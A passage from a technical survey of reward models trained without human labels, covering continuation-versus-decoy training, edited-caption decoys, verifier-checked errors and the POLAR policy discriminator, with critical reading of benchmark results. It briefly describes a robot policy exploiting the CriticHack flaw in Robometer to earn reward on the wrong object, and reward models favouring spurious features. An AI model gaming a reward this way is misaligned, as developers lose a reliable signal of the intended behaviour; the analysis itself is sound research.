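The ideal score is log 9, or about 2.2, higher for geometry than for other topics, but it is the same for correct and wrong geometry. This is because correct geometry texts are four times as common as wrong ones among both the winners and the losers. A correct geometry text therefore beats a wrong one with probability 0.72 × 0.10 = 0.072, and a wrong one beats a correct one with the same probability, 0.18 × 0.40 = 0.072.

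Li, Fan and colleagues prove that this cancellation holds for any number of topics and any share of correct texts, if the share is the same for every prefix and topic. Neither more data nor better text helps. If a filter raised the share of correct texts from 80% to 99%, it would raise it among the decoys too, and the two ratios for geometry would still be 1.8.

### When it does not

Let $\eta_p$ be the share of correct texts among the on-topic continuations of the prefix, and $\eta_0$ the share among on-topic decoys. The ideal score puts a correct text ahead of a wrong one on the same topic by

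$$\log\frac{\eta_p}{1-\eta_p}-\log\frac{\eta_0}{1-\eta_0}.$$

So quality counts in favour of a continuation only if correct texts are more common after this prefix than among the decoys.

This can happen when the prefix reveals a reliable source. If 80% of the decoys on a topic are correct and the prefix comes from a textbook whose continuations are correct 95% of the time, the correct text scores 1.6 higher than the wrong text. But if the prefix comes from a forum where only 60% of continuations are correct, the *wrong* text scores 1.0 higher, because errors are more typical of the forum than of the whole collection. Since the score favors whatever is characteristic of the source, a developer who wants correct answers from a chatbot would have to write prompts that look like the start of a textbook.

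The score also reflects quality when the correct continuation depends on the prefix. For example, 108 is the right answer to 27 × 4 but the wrong answer to most other questions. Suppose a collection contains a hundred such questions, all equally common and all with different answers. Each question gets the right answer 80% of the time and otherwise one of the other 99 answers at random. Every answer makes up 1% of the decoys, so the right answer to a given question has a ratio of 0.8/0.01 = 80, and each wrong answer has a ratio of about 0.2. In natural log, the right answer leads by 6.0, much more than geometry's lead of 2.2 over other topics.

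Much of mathematics is like this, because the answer to a problem depends on the numbers in it. Errors that writers make regardless of the question, such as a popular misconception or a habit of skipping steps, are closer to the geometry example, and they cancel.

Even where the ideal score rewards correctness, the network may not learn to reward it. Most decoys come from pages on other topics, so the network can reject them by topic alone. A comparison's effect on the network is proportional to the probability the network assigned to the wrong outcome. That probability is 50% when the two scores are equal, but only 0.7% when the topic already makes the true continuation's score 5 points higher. The network therefore learns to check the answer mainly from decoys on the same topic. If the collection covered 1,000 equally common topics, only about 220 of the 220,000 comparisons would include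 such a decoy.

Fan and colleagues argue instead that decoys from the same collection as the true continuation share its topic, style and vocabulary, so the network has to use finer details to tell them apart. This is true of style and partly true of vocabulary, but the topics can be very different, as with a page about boxes and a discussion of light.

An experiment with image captions shows how little the easy version of the task can teach. Li, Fan and colleagues trained a model with 2 billion parameters to prefer an image's own caption to the caption of another image. It reached 99% accuracy on this task. On Multimodal RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model agrees with human judgements of answers about images, it scored 55.9%, compared with 56.3% for the same model without the training. (Captions with small errors edited in made more useful decoys.)

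### Features that ought not to matter

The density ratio also determines how irrelevant features affect the score. According to Li, Fan and colleagues, the NeurIPS 2026 version of Fan and colleagues' paper includes an invariance theorem that gives the weight of a *nuisance*, a feature that ought not to matter, in the ideal score.

According to the formula, a nuisance has no weight in the ideal score if, among texts that are otherwise alike, it is equally common in the true continuations and the decoys. It has weight if the prefix helps to predict it. For example, a page that starts with formulas in a certain notation usually continues in that notation, so the ideal score rewards an answer for matching the question's notation.

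Every continuation has exactly 1,024 tokens, so training never compares a long text with a short one. This doesn't rule out a bias towards long answers because, as Li, Fan and colleagues point out, holding a nuisance variable fixed leaves its weight undetermined rather than setting it to zero. The trained network will still score both a 50-token answer and a 500-token one, and nothing in the training data determines which score should be higher.

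### Scores on RewardBench

RewardBench 2 is a harder successor to RewardBench. On most of its questions, a reward model has to pick the best of four answers, so guessing scores about 25%. Fan and colleagues report that training Llama-3.2-3B on 11 million tokens raised its overall score by up to 7.7 points and its mathematics score by up to 16.1. The training text was all mathematical, but the model also gained 5.4 points on safety and 7.4 on the remaining parts.

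Before training, the model scored at the level of guessing, averaging about 26% across five different sets of random weights in the scoring layer (95% confidence interval 22.3% to 29.7%). The table shows four models' scores after training. The last column gives the highest score in Fan and colleagues' list of models of similar size.

| Starting model | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | Best of similar size on RewardBench 2 |
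|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 60.0 | 33.2 | 64.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 65.6 | 36.2 | 75.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 70.0 | 46.2 | 75.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 73.8 | 57.0 | 68.8 |

Fan and colleagues emphasise that all four models rank in the top ten for their size on RewardBench 2, but this is less impressive than it sounds because the lists are short. The smallest model came third out of four, with about half the score of the model in second place. Llama-3.2-3B came ninth out of twelve. The larger Qwen model did much better, coming fifth out of eleven, but the Qwen models were already instruction-tuned and started with higher scores, so their final scores do not measure how much they gained from training on continuations.

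Llama-3.2-3B rose clearly above chance in these results, so the network learned something that carries over to judging answers. It may not have learned to recognise quality, though, because a measure of fit will also pick the better answer whenever the worse ones fit the question less well, for instance by drifting off the subject or using the wrong numbers.

### What changed the gains

Fan and colleagues retrained Llama-3.2-3B, changing one part of the recipe at a time. The standard recipe uses batches of 32, the FineMath collection, cuts that can fall mid-sentence, and the centring term. The numbers are percentage-point gains on RewardBench 2.

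| Recipe | Overall | Mathematics | Safety | Other parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 7.7 | 16.1 | 5.4 | 7.4 |
| Batches of 16 | 6.7 | 10.7 | 8.3 | 7.7 |
| Batches of 8 | 1.0 | 9.6 | 3.4 | 0.6 |
| InfiMM-WebMath instead of FineMath | 5.3 | 14.2 | 4.4 | 5.1 |
| Cuts between sentences only | 0.8 | 4.6 | 1.7 | 3.5 |
| No centring | 6.4 | 16.9 | 5.9 | 8.6 |

Each gain in these rows is the highest point of its own curve during training, and the curves peaked at different times, so the gains in a row may not all come from the same version of the model. This is why, without centring, the gain was larger on all three parts than with the standard recipe but smaller overall, and why, with cuts between sentences, the overall gain was smaller than the gain on any part. A developer without a labelled benchmark would not know when to stop training to get a peak gain. Reporting peaks also exaggerates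 small gains, because the highest point of a curve that only fluctuates is still above its start.

The starting score varied by several points depending on the random weights, so differences of one or two points in the table mean little. The effects of using the smallest batches and of cutting between sentences are large enough to take seriously.

**Batch size.** In theory, batch size should not matter, because each comparison involves only one decoy and the ideal score is the same however many decoys there are. In practice, a larger batch yields more comparisons from the same text. Fan and colleagues note that the number of comparisons per batch grows almost with the square of the batch size. But larger batches also mean fewer batches, so the total for a fixed amount of text grows only in proportion to batch size, from about 50,000 comparisons with batches of 8 to 220,000 with batches of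 32. Computation grows in proportion too, so batches of 32 took four times as much as batches of 8. For the larger Qwen model, bigger batches brought little benefit, and Fan and colleagues used batches of 8.

**Data quality.** Fan and colleagues conclude from the fourth row that better text gives larger gains. But the two collections differ in many ways, and both versions had already been filtered to keep only the highest-rated pages. The comparison shows that the choice of collection may matter, but it doesn't show that quality is the reason. If quality does help, it may be because each part of a careful piece of writing depends more closely on what came before. The geometry example suggests that quality doesn't help by making the winners better than the losers, since both come from the same pages.

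**Centring.** The centring term made little difference to the benchmark and a large one to the selection of answers, described below.

### Does cutting sentences in half help for the wrong reason?

Where the cut falls has the largest effect in the table. The overall gain was 7.7 points with cuts in the middle of sentences and 0.8 with cuts only between sentences. On their project page, Fan and colleagues suggest that mid-sentence cuts make the decoys harder to tell from the true continuation, so the network has to learn finer distinctions of meaning.

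Mid-sentence cuts make the task easier in one respect. Suppose a prefix ends with "find the length of the longest". The true continuation starts with a noun, such as "rod". A network can reject a decoy that starts with "is therefore equal to" from the grammar of its first few words, without using the mathematics. If grammar ruled out three-quarters of the decoys and the network chose at random on the rest, it would get 87.5% of its comparisons right. This clue disappears when every continuation starts with a new sentence, because almost any of them could then grammatically follow any prefix.

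The network must have learned more than how to check the grammar at the join, though. The answers in RewardBench 2 do not complete a half-finished sentence, so this skill alone would not have improved its score there, yet mid-sentence cuts produced by far the larger gain. This may be because the words after a mid-sentence cut depend on meaning as well as grammar. If a prefix ends with "a box 2 m wide, 3 m long and 6 m high has a volume of", the grammar requires a number, but identifying 36 as the right one takes a calculation. A new sentence could start in many more ways, so its first words are weaker evidence of whether it belongs.

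The versions also differed in more than the position of the cut. For the version with whole sentences, Fan and colleagues split each document into sentence-like units, packed these into blocks, discarded the short blocks and cut each remaining block at the boundary closest to the intended length. They also added an end marker. The continuations therefore varied in length, and the network could have learned to rely on length or the marker, neither of which helps on the benchmark.

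A cleaner test would keep the mid-sentence cuts but delete the first fifty or so tokens of every continuation, true or decoy. This would remove the grammatical cues where the prefix meets the continuation, but keep the subject and most of the reasoning. If the gain remained, grammar would not be the cause. Another test would use only decoys whose first words fit the prefix grammatically.

Fan and colleagues also report evidence that the network did not rely on a simple trick throughout. The gap between the scores of true continuations and decoys stopped growing after 1.5 to 2 million tokens, less than a fifth of the way through training, but the benchmark scores kept rising over the full 11 million. The network was apparently still changing in ways that affected its judgement of answers after it had learned to separate most of the pairs.

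### Choosing among several answers

Fan and colleagues also tested their reward models with *best-of-N selection*, which keeps the highest-scoring of $N$ answers from a policy. $N$ went up to 32, and the policies were three Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. Two of the four tasks, GSM8K and MATH500 (500 problems from MATH), were mathematical. The others were ToxiGen, where the policy classifies statements as hateful or not, and IFEval, which tests whether it follows instructions exactly.

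Selection generally raised accuracy, more reliably for the larger policies. The reward model trained from Llama-3.2-3B gave modest or negligible gains with the smallest policy and clear gains with the others. The one trained from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave much larger gains, which often kept growing with $N$.

Two Skywork reward models, trained on 26 million curated preference pairs, did better than the Qwen-based model in most settings. The gap narrowed as the policy became stronger, and on MATH500 and ToxiGen the Qwen-based model sometimes beat at least one of them. This is a good result for a model trained without preference labels. But the Skywork models started from Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, so the comparison is partly between Qwen and Llama.

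The summary figure for each test is again a peak, here the highest accuracy at any $N$. On GSM8K with the largest policy, the centred reward model gained 5.2 points by this measure and the uncentred one gained 2.8. These figures understate the difference, because accuracy with the centred model rose with $N$ and then levelled off, while accuracy with the uncentred model peaked at a small $N$ and then fell. By $N = 32$, the answers the uncentred model selected were worse than answers picked at random.

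Centring must have changed the order in which the model ranks answers, because neither the offset for each prompt nor shrinking all the scores by the same factor affects which answer wins. A likely reason is that the penalty grows with the square of the score, so it restrains the most extreme scores most. Without the penalty, the model can give an enormous score to an answer with one feature that happened to identify true continuations in the web text. Such answers are rare, but the more answers a developer samples, the more likely one of them is to have the feature and win.

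### Training a policy on the score

Fan and colleagues then used the Qwen-based reward model to train two policies on MATH and GSM8K. Their control was the same Qwen model with its scoring layer left at its random starting weights. The table shows the percentage of test problems that each policy solved.

| Source of the reward | 3B policy, MATH | 3B policy, GSM8K | 8B policy, MATH | 8B policy, GSM8K |
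|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 26.8 | 78.9 | 42.3 | 87.6 |
| Untrained reward model | 39.9 | 81.2 | 42.8 | 87.9 |
| Trained on continuations | 42.0 | 82.3 | 43.7 | 88.6 |
| Skywork, 3B | 43.9 | 81.9 | 46.5 | 88.4 |
| Skywork, 8B | 41.9 | 83.3 | 44.7 | 88.2 |

The most striking gain is in the first column, where the smaller policy rose from 26.8% to 42.0% on MATH. The same policy reached 39.9% with the untrained reward model, so 13.1 of the 15.2 points gained required no training on continuations. The remaining 2.1 points are the best estimate of what that training contributed.

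A reward model with random weights probably raises accuracy without teaching any mathematics. The random layer takes as input the internal features of a capable language model, and some combination of these may happen to score complete or tidy answers higher. The policies could write at most 512 tokens per answer, so a reward that made long answers shorter would also have raised accuracy by letting more of them finish. One policy solved 27% of the problems at the start and 40% after training on an arbitrary score, so it was presumably failing many of them at first for reasons other than not knowing the mathematics.

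In all four columns, the reward model trained on continuations did better than the untrained one, by 2.1, 1.1, 0.9 and 0.7 points. The consistency is encouraging, but the differences are small. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so the 1.1- and 0.7-point differences there are about 15 and 9 problems. Every result also comes from whichever of five passes through the training problems gave the highest test accuracy. This makes all the trained policies look better relative to the first row, though it should affect the different reward models about equally.

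On MATH, the smaller Skywork model beat the untrained one by 4.0 and 3.7 points, two to four times the gain from training on continuations. On GSM8K, the reward models scored too close together to rank. The larger policy already solved nearly 88% of these problems, which left little room for any reward model to improve its results.

### A first stage before human preferences

Training on continuations may be more useful as preparation for training on human preferences than as a replacement for it. Fan and colleagues trained three versions of Llama-3.2-3B on the same curated preference data: the plain base model, a version they had first trained on continuations, and the instruction-tuned model that developers normally start from. The table shows how much the preference data raised each version's score on RewardBench 2.

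| Starting point | Overall | Mathematics | Safety | Other parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.5 | 19.7 | 8.1 | 1.6 |
| Base model trained on continuations | 10.4 | 21.4 | 24.4 | 2.0 |
| Instruction-tuned model | 13.1 | 19.4 | 22.6 | 7.8 |

These figures were measured at the end of training, not at the peak. The continuation stage closed more than half of the gap between the base model and the instruction-tuned one, using only raw web text. Nearly all of the improvement was in safety, which is surprising after training on mathematics. The stage helped very little on the other parts, and Fan and colleagues suspect that the model forgot some of what it had learned when the data changed.

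The cancellation of quality matters less when this training is followed by training on preference data. The model can learn which answers are better from the preference data, so the earlier stage only has to give it features that make this easier to learn. A network that has learned to judge whether a text follows from its prefix may well have some of those features.

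## How the choice of decoys decides which reward is learned

A network trained to tell real continuations from decoys learns how the two differ, ideally as the ratio of their probability densities. The recordings determine only one of those densities, so changing the decoys can change the reward even if the recordings stay the same. Researchers have tried using edited copies of the real data, a policy's own mistakes and the outputs of other policies as decoys.

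### Decoys made by editing

A network can reject most unrelated decoys by their topic. To prevent this, Li and colleagues, in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, make most decoys by altering the real item. They use images with captions written by people, and a simple program changes a detail in the caption, such as turning a red fence blue. In one of their datasets, about two-thirds of the decoys swap words for colour, number, size or position. Most of the others replace the end of the caption with the end of another caption, or shuffle its sentences and drop some. The remaining 8% are captions of other images. The program makes 22,000 pairs in ten seconds on one processor core, and nobody has to label them.

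Most of the reward model is an existing network, Qwen3-VL, which takes in both images and text. Its weights stay frozen. For each token of the caption, one of its layers outputs a list of numbers, 2,048 of them in the smallest version. Averaging these lists over the caption gives a vector $h$, and the score is a weighted sum of its entries:

$$s(x,y)=w\cdot h(x,y).$$

Here $x$ is the image and $y$ the caption. Training adjusts only the weights $w$, called a *linear head*, so it can change how much each existing feature counts but cannot create new features of images or text. Li and colleagues did use human labels in one step, relying on a labelled benchmark to choose which layer to take the features from. On a version with 4 billion parameters, the chosen layer scored 5.8 points higher than the last layer.

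On VL-RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model agrees with human judgements of answers about images, a small head added to the 32-billion-parameter version scored 72.4%, compared with 65.8% for GPT-4o. The two scored about the same on Multimodal RewardBench. On a third benchmark, the same network scored 64.6% when Li and colleagues asked it to judge the answers and 59.9% with the head, so the head captures only part of the network's ability to judge them.

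The model from the previous section that was trained only with captions of other images as decoys scored 55.9% on Multimodal RewardBench. A similar model trained with edited captions as decoys scored 58.2%. Li and colleagues, who trained the whole network in both cases rather than just a head, found that the unrelated captions had strengthened a bias related to length and style. Most of the edits leave length and style unchanged.

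*CriticHack* (2026) describes a related failure in Robometer, a reward model for robots. Robometer responds to the task in an instruction but not to the object named, so a policy can earn reward for performing the task on the wrong object. The paper recommends adding decoys that show the same action on another object in the scene.

### Why edits can recover the ordering of quality

In the geometry example from the previous section, 80% of texts were correct whatever the prefix, and unrelated decoys made quality cancel out of the ideal score. Li and colleagues use the same simplified model to show what editing changes. Suppose an edit turns a correct text into a wrong one, or a wrong text into a correct one, without changing the topic. Training always treats the original as the winner. The correct version then wins 80% of the comparisons and the wrong version 20%, so the ideal score puts the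 correct version ahead by log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4. If a share $\eta$ of the originals is correct, the lead is

$$\log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}.$$

The lead is positive whenever more than half of the originals are correct, so the captions don't have to be perfect.

Real edits differ from this model in two ways. First, they rarely correct a mistake. If the fence is green, changing "red" to "blue" leaves the caption wrong. If only one in ten edits to a wrong caption corrects it, correct texts beat wrong ones 40 times as often as they lose to them, and the lead grows to 3.7. Second, real edits can change more than correctness. A spliced caption may read awkwardly, and a network could learn to detect awkwardness instead of errors.

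Li and colleagues tested for this with edits that kept the caption true. Their 2-billion-parameter model scored the original higher than the edited version 51% of the time, so it was not simply detecting edits. Log-probability, by contrast, was higher for the original caption 91% of the time. The 8-billion-parameter model scored the original higher only 29% of the time, so it had some other bias towards edited text. When the edits introduced an error, both models scored the original higher at least 93% of the time.

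Editing works only if the original writers' choices depend on what the developer wants, which for captions means that people mostly describe what is in the picture. In the corridor, suppose the decoy for each walk is its mirror image, with left and right steps swapped. If the walkers head for the reward with $b=2$, a walk that ends at the reward is $e^4$, or about 55, times as common as its mirror image, so the ideal score puts it 4 points ahead. Decoys from other walks gave it no lead. If the walkers choose each step by tossing a coin, a walk and its mirror image are equally common, so the lead is zero. If they always go left, the network learns to prefer the left end wherever the reward is.

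### How the pairs set the direction of the reward

The linear head makes it possible to say exactly how the decoys affect what the model learns. Let $d=h^+-h^-$ be the difference between the vectors of the winning and losing captions in a pair. With a penalty of $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$ on large weights, the Bradley–Terry loss has exactly one minimum, and it satisfies

$$w=\frac{\beta}{\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{d}{1+e^{\beta\,w\cdot d}}\Big].$$

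The constant $\beta$ scales the scores. The fraction multiplies each difference by the probability that the head still assigns to the wrong outcome. The weights are therefore an average of the differences between winners and losers, in which the pairs with the highest such probability count most.

For example, suppose the network has two features. The first is 1 if the colours in the caption are right and 0 otherwise, and the second does the same for numbers. Editing a colour changes only the first, and editing a number changes only the second. With $\beta=1$ and $\lambda=0.1$, the weights depend on the mix of edits as follows.

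| Edits in training | Weight on colour | Weight on number |
|---|---|---|
| 90% colour, 10% number | 1.56 | 0.40 |
| 10% colour, 90% number | 0.40 | 1.56 |

Both heads rank a fully correct caption above one with a single mistake, so both score 100% on a benchmark made of such pairs. They disagree on whether a caption with the wrong colour is better than one with the wrong number. Training a policy on the first head's scores would push it harder to get colours right, while the second head's scores would push it harder to get numbers right.

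Li and colleagues note that this result describes the exact minimum of the loss, while their training method applies the penalty differently. They therefore relied on experiments to show how heads behave in practice.

### Two heads with almost the same score

For the main experiment, Li and colleagues sorted the edited captions by how much each edit lowered the score from CLIP, an older model that measures how well a text matches an image. They trained one head on the quarter of edits that lowered the score most and another on the quarter that lowered it least, with 15,000 pairs for each head.

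| Test | Edits CLIP barely registered | Edits CLIP registered strongly |
|---|---|---|
| Multimodal RewardBench, five categories | 59.7% | 60.3% |
| VL-RewardBench, hallucination | 72.0% | 78.4% |
| VL-RewardBench, reasoning | 63.4% | 56.8% |

The two heads differ by 0.6 points on the first benchmark and by 6.4 points on hallucination, which here means describing something that isn't in the image. The head that does better on the hallucination pairs does worse on the reasoning pairs. The hallucination gap is about 48 of 749 pairs and the reasoning gap about 21 of 317, so the reasoning gap is less certain.

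It is unclear which property of the edits caused the difference. CLIP can process only 77 tokens, and the captions average 150 words. In 43% of pairs, the edit comes after CLIP's limit, and the quarter of pairs whose edits registered least all come from this group. The two heads may therefore have learned from different parts of the caption as well as from different kinds of error. Either way, the choice of pairs changed the reward, though the change barely showed on the first benchmark.

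Two-thirds of the edits don't change the caption's length, so, like the fixed-length web texts, they don't determine how much weight the reward model gives to length. When trained with the same recipe, the 2-billion-parameter model tended to give higher scores to shorter answers (a correlation of −0.57 with length), and the 8-billion-parameter model to longer ones (+0.44). The smaller model scored 99.8% in the safety category of Multimodal RewardBench and the larger one 18.7%, results that Li and colleagues attribute to length.

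In another experiment, Li and colleagues used winners and losers from different authors, training a head to prefer a person's caption of an image to a language model's. The head scored 36.0% on Multimodal RewardBench, well below the 50% expected from guessing. It had learned to recognise human writing, which doesn't help when a language model wrote both answers. When the head chose among a model's own captions, its picks contained more hallucinations than random picks did.

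### The policy's own checked errors

Heads trained on edited captions can detect an inserted error, but they helped little in choosing among captions a model had written itself. In theory, their score measures how much an answer differs from edited captions, and a model's own hallucinations may not resemble edits such as a swapped colour or a misplaced sentence ending.

Li and colleagues therefore took the decoys from the policy. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt and checked each one with a *verifier*, a program that takes little compute to run. For captions, the verifier checks for mentions of objects that are absent from the image. For questions, it compares the answer with an answer key. They then paired answers that passed with answers that failed on the same prompt, which gave 3,462 training pairs. The policy generated both answers in each pair, so the head could not succeed by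 recognising their source.

The table shows how often the chosen caption mentioned an absent object, averaged over two sets of images and two caption-writing models.

| How the caption was chosen | Captions with a hallucinated object |
|---|---|
| Greedy decoding, with no selection | 37% |
| Best of 16, by a head trained on edits | 40% |
| Best of 16, by a head trained on checked errors | 32% |
| Best of 16, by a perfect judge | 8% |

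The head trained on checked errors reduced the rate by 5.1 points (95% confidence interval 3.1 to 7.1) compared with greedy decoding. When Li and colleagues left one of the image sets out of training, the rate on that set still fell by 4.1 points. The gap between this head and the perfect judge is the room left for improvement.

Although the same head was better at avoiding this policy's hallucinations, it was worse at judging those of other models. In the hallucination category of VL-RewardBench, its accuracy was 68.8%, compared with 76.9% for the edit-trained head it replaced. Its accuracy on the whole benchmark was 61.5%, compared with 67.9% for the edit-trained head.

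Bayes' rule helps to explain this. The ideal score compares the probability of an answer among the policy's successes with its probability among the policy's failures:

$$\frac{P(y\mid x,\text{pass})}{P(y\mid x,\text{fail})}=\frac{P(\text{pass}\mid x,y)}{P(\text{fail}\mid x,y)}\times\frac{P(\text{fail}\mid x)}{P(\text{pass}\mid x)}.$$

The last factor is the same for every answer to a prompt, so the ideal score ranks answers by their odds of passing the verifier. That ranking is right for choosing among the policy's answers, but the head is trained only on answers that this policy tends to give. The benchmark contains other models' answers, with errors that annotators selected and that Li and colleagues consider closer to edits. Also, 70% of the training pairs were question-answering, which left fewer examples of hallucination in captions.

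With the 4-billion-parameter version, starting from the edit-trained weights avoided the drop. A head that started from those weights and continued on checked errors scored 69.0% on VL-RewardBench, slightly above the edit-trained head's 68.0%. A head trained on checked errors from scratch scored 61.6%. With the 2-billion-parameter version, the starting point made almost no difference.

In this method the information about the reward comes from the verifier. Without it, nothing would show which of the 16 answers are better, because all of them are samples from one policy. The head therefore learns the verifier's standard, including its gaps. Li and colleagues used the same object check to label the captions and to measure the improvement. They acknowledge that the result shows fewer mentions of absent objects, not that the captions are more truthful overall or just as informative. A head that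 favoured vague captions could also have improved the measure.

The method also worked for generated images, where the verifier checked the objects and their colours, number and positions. Choosing the best of 12 images with a head trained on checked errors raised the pass rate by 5.4 points over a random choice, while a head trained on edited captions lowered it by 6.5 points.

However, selecting answers is easier than improving the policy. Li and colleagues also trained the caption model directly on pairs of its own captions. The share of captions with a hallucination fell from 44.6% to 41.4% when the verifier chose the better caption in each pair, and to 41.2% when the choice was random. The verifier's labels therefore had no clear benefit over random ones for training the policy.

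### Learning to recognise a policy

Decoys can also come from other policies. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents POLAR, a method that trains a network to recognise whether the same language model wrote both texts in a pair.

They took the openings of texts from a standard training collection, each up to 1,024 tokens long, and had language models continue them. For each opening $p$, they picked two models at random. Model A wrote two continuations, $a_1$ and $a_2$, and model B wrote one, $b$. The network takes in the opening and two continuations, the first as a reference and the second as a candidate. It learns to score the pair by the same author higher, using the Bradley–Terry loss:

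$$L=\log\Big(1+e^{\,r(p,a_1,b)-r(p,a_1,a_2)}\Big).$$

The pool contained 53 base models, 53 instruction-tuned models and 78 checkpoints from a single model's training. They generated 3.6 trillion tokens, over 300,000 times as much text as in the web experiments by Fan and colleagues. The sampling had to be neither too predictable nor too random, because either extreme made the models harder to characterise. Some models tended to repeat themselves endlessly. Dou and colleagues cut these loops short but kept signs of the repetition, since it helps to identify the model.

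POLAR has two versions, with 1.8 and 7 billion parameters, and both started from an existing language model. Training the larger one on this task took 175 hours on 912 GPUs, so the method needs a lot of compute even though it avoids human labels.

### Why several policies help

Contrasting different policies can prevent the cancellation that unrelated decoys cause. If the policies differ in how often they are right, correctness helps identify which one wrote the text.

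Suppose the pool has two policies, one right 90% of the time and the other 50%. If the reference is right, it came from the better policy with probability 64%. Another answer from the same policy as the reference is then right 76% of the time, and an answer from the other policy 64% of the time. The ideal score is therefore 0.55 higher for a right candidate than for a wrong one.

If the reference is wrong, it probably came from the worse policy, and the same calculation gives the wrong candidate a score 1.34 higher than the correct one. The network has learned to use correctness to tell the policies apart, but the reference determines whether a correct answer gets a higher or lower score. If both policies were right 80% of the time, correctness would not affect the score with either reference.

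The training data don't determine which way the reward ranks answers, because each policy serves as model A and as model B equally often. Dou and colleagues designed the method this way deliberately. They argue that a criterion for ranking answers often has an opposite that reverses the ranking, so the first stage of training should not favor either one.

For a simpler case, suppose one walker in the corridor always goes left and another always goes right, wherever the reward is. Their recordings contain no information about the reward, but a network trained on both can learn to distinguish walks to the left from walks to the right. If someone then provides one walk known to have reached the reward, the network can score new walks by their similarity to it. A network trained only on the left-going walker has no basis for scoring a walk to the right.

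Language models' outputs differ in length, layout and recurring phrases as well as in correctness, and the first three may be easier to recognise. POLAR can therefore learn to reward a good policy's style along with its good answers.

### Where POLAR gets its direction

POLAR uses two sources of information about which policy is desirable. The first is human judgement. After the initial training, Dou and colleagues fine-tuned the network on 150,000 prompts, each with three answers that people had ranked. The best answer served as the reference, and the network learned to score the second-best answer above the worst. This stage took about half an hour on 16 GPUs.

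Fine-tuning on human rankings raised the smaller network's accuracy from 66.3% to 74.0% in a test on human preferences. The network received the top-ranked answer as a reference and had to choose between the second and third. A general-purpose measure of text similarity, with no training on policies or rankings, scored 65.5%, so by this test, learning to recognise policies had on its own added little to ordinary similarity. Dou and colleagues also released *POLAR 7B Base*, a version without the human rankings, for developers who want to fine-tune it to their own preferences.

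The second source is the reference answer for each prompt. Dou and colleagues used POLAR to train policies on 1.25 million prompts, with reference answers written by GPT-4o, OpenAI o1, DeepSeek-R1 or DeepSeek-V3. No human annotators were involved at this point, but the developers of those models had already put a great deal of work into making their answers good, and the policy benefits from some of that work through POLAR.

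A developer can also specify the desirable side with examples alone. In *Fake it till You Make it*, Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2025) train a network to distinguish a chosen set of images from an image generator's ordinary output. When they used 500 images chosen for quality, volunteers preferred the trained generator's pictures to the original's in 74.4% of comparisons. When they used safe images instead, with decoys generated from unsafe prompts, a measure of inappropriate content fell from 42 to 18, but the generator's images also matched their prompts less well. The procedure was much the same in both cases, and the choice of images determined what the generator learned. Liu and colleagues warn that poor examples would produce a poor reward.

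### What the contrast between policies added

Dou and colleagues trained four language models with POLAR and with several ordinary reward models, then tested them on 20 benchmarks. The table compares the larger version of POLAR with the 72-billion-parameter WorldPM, the best of the ordinary reward models.

| Policy | Before training | Trained with WorldPM | Trained with POLAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM3-8B | 56.5 | 60.5 | 63.2 |
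| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.4 | 49.6 | 56.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55.0 | 58.8 | 60.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 64.5 | 67.2 | 70.5 |

POLAR scored highest in every row despite being a tenth of WorldPM's size. But POLAR had reference answers to compare with, which WorldPM is not designed to use. Dou and colleagues tried adding the references to the ordinary reward models' prompts, but this generally made the trained policies worse. They also trained three of the policies to imitate the references directly. One of these, InternLM3-8B, then scored 56.4, no better than before, so access to good answers does not explain the gain by itself.

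To separate the contributions, they trained reward models of the same size on the same human rankings, with and without the other parts of the method. The first version of the paper reports accuracy on human preferences, and both versions report results with InternLM3-8B as the policy.

| Reward model | Preference accuracy, 1.8B | Preference accuracy, 7B | Policy's score, 1.8B | Policy's score, 7B |
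|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human rankings only | 63.3 | 70.8 | 57.6 | 59.7 |
| With references | 72.6 | 76.5 | 59.5 | 60.8 |
| With references and policy recognition | 74.0 | 76.3 | 62.6 | 63.2 |

Dou and colleagues observe that a reward model's accuracy on the preference test does not predict how well it will train a policy. Learning to recognise policies made no difference to the larger model's preference accuracy, but it raised the trained policy's score by 2.4 points. For the smaller model, the policy's score rose by 3.1 points. One possible reason is that a policy in training starts to write answers unlike those in the human rankings, and a network trained on the output of 184 different models handles them better.

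With the larger POLAR, InternLM3-8B improved by 13.3 points on general chat benchmarks but by only 2.1 on mathematics. This may be because the reward mainly made the policy answer more like stronger models, but the policy was also already good at mathematics and had less to gain there.

Some published examples show how much the form of an answer affects its score. In one, the question is how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry", and the reference gives the correct answer in one short sentence. POLAR gives the same answer in slightly different words a score of −1.3, and a short wrong answer −9.9. A correct answer that first spells out the word and counts the letters gets −6.5. Compared with the reworded answer, it loses more than half as many points as the wrong answer does, only because it takes a longer route than the reference. In another example, the task is to summarise a novel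 in one witty sentence. An original and accurate summary scores −6.9, slightly above a near-copy of the reference with wrong details at −7.7. POLAR therefore measures more than overlap in wording, but it can still give a good answer a low score for being different from the reference. Dou and colleagues suggest using several references for each prompt, which would make the score depend less on the form of any one reference.

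## Scoring a step by how its continuation is expected to turn out

POLAR needs human rankings or a reference answer to show which policy is better. Other methods start with more information, either a label for each finished trajectory, such as whether the final answer is correct, or a reward model that can already score complete answers. They train a network to estimate the reward an unfinished trajectory will receive. This spreads a reward known at the end over the earlier steps, so that training can reward the steps that helped, but it does not discover the reward itself.

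For example, if the observer in the corridor knows that the reward is at the right end, they can score the coin-tosser's step from cell 3 to cell 4 at its advantage of 1/4 before the walk is over. Without knowing which end had the reward, they could not tell from the same walks whether cell 4 was worth 3/4 or 1/4.

### Making every token predict the final score

An ordinary reward model for text outputs a number at every token, but its training uses only the number at the last one. The earlier outputs are close to noise. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, introduces Temporally Coherent Reward Modeling (TCRM), which turns each of them into an estimate of the final score. It adds two terms to the Bradley–Terry loss. If $r_k$ is the output after token $k$ and $K$ is the last token, the terms for one answer are

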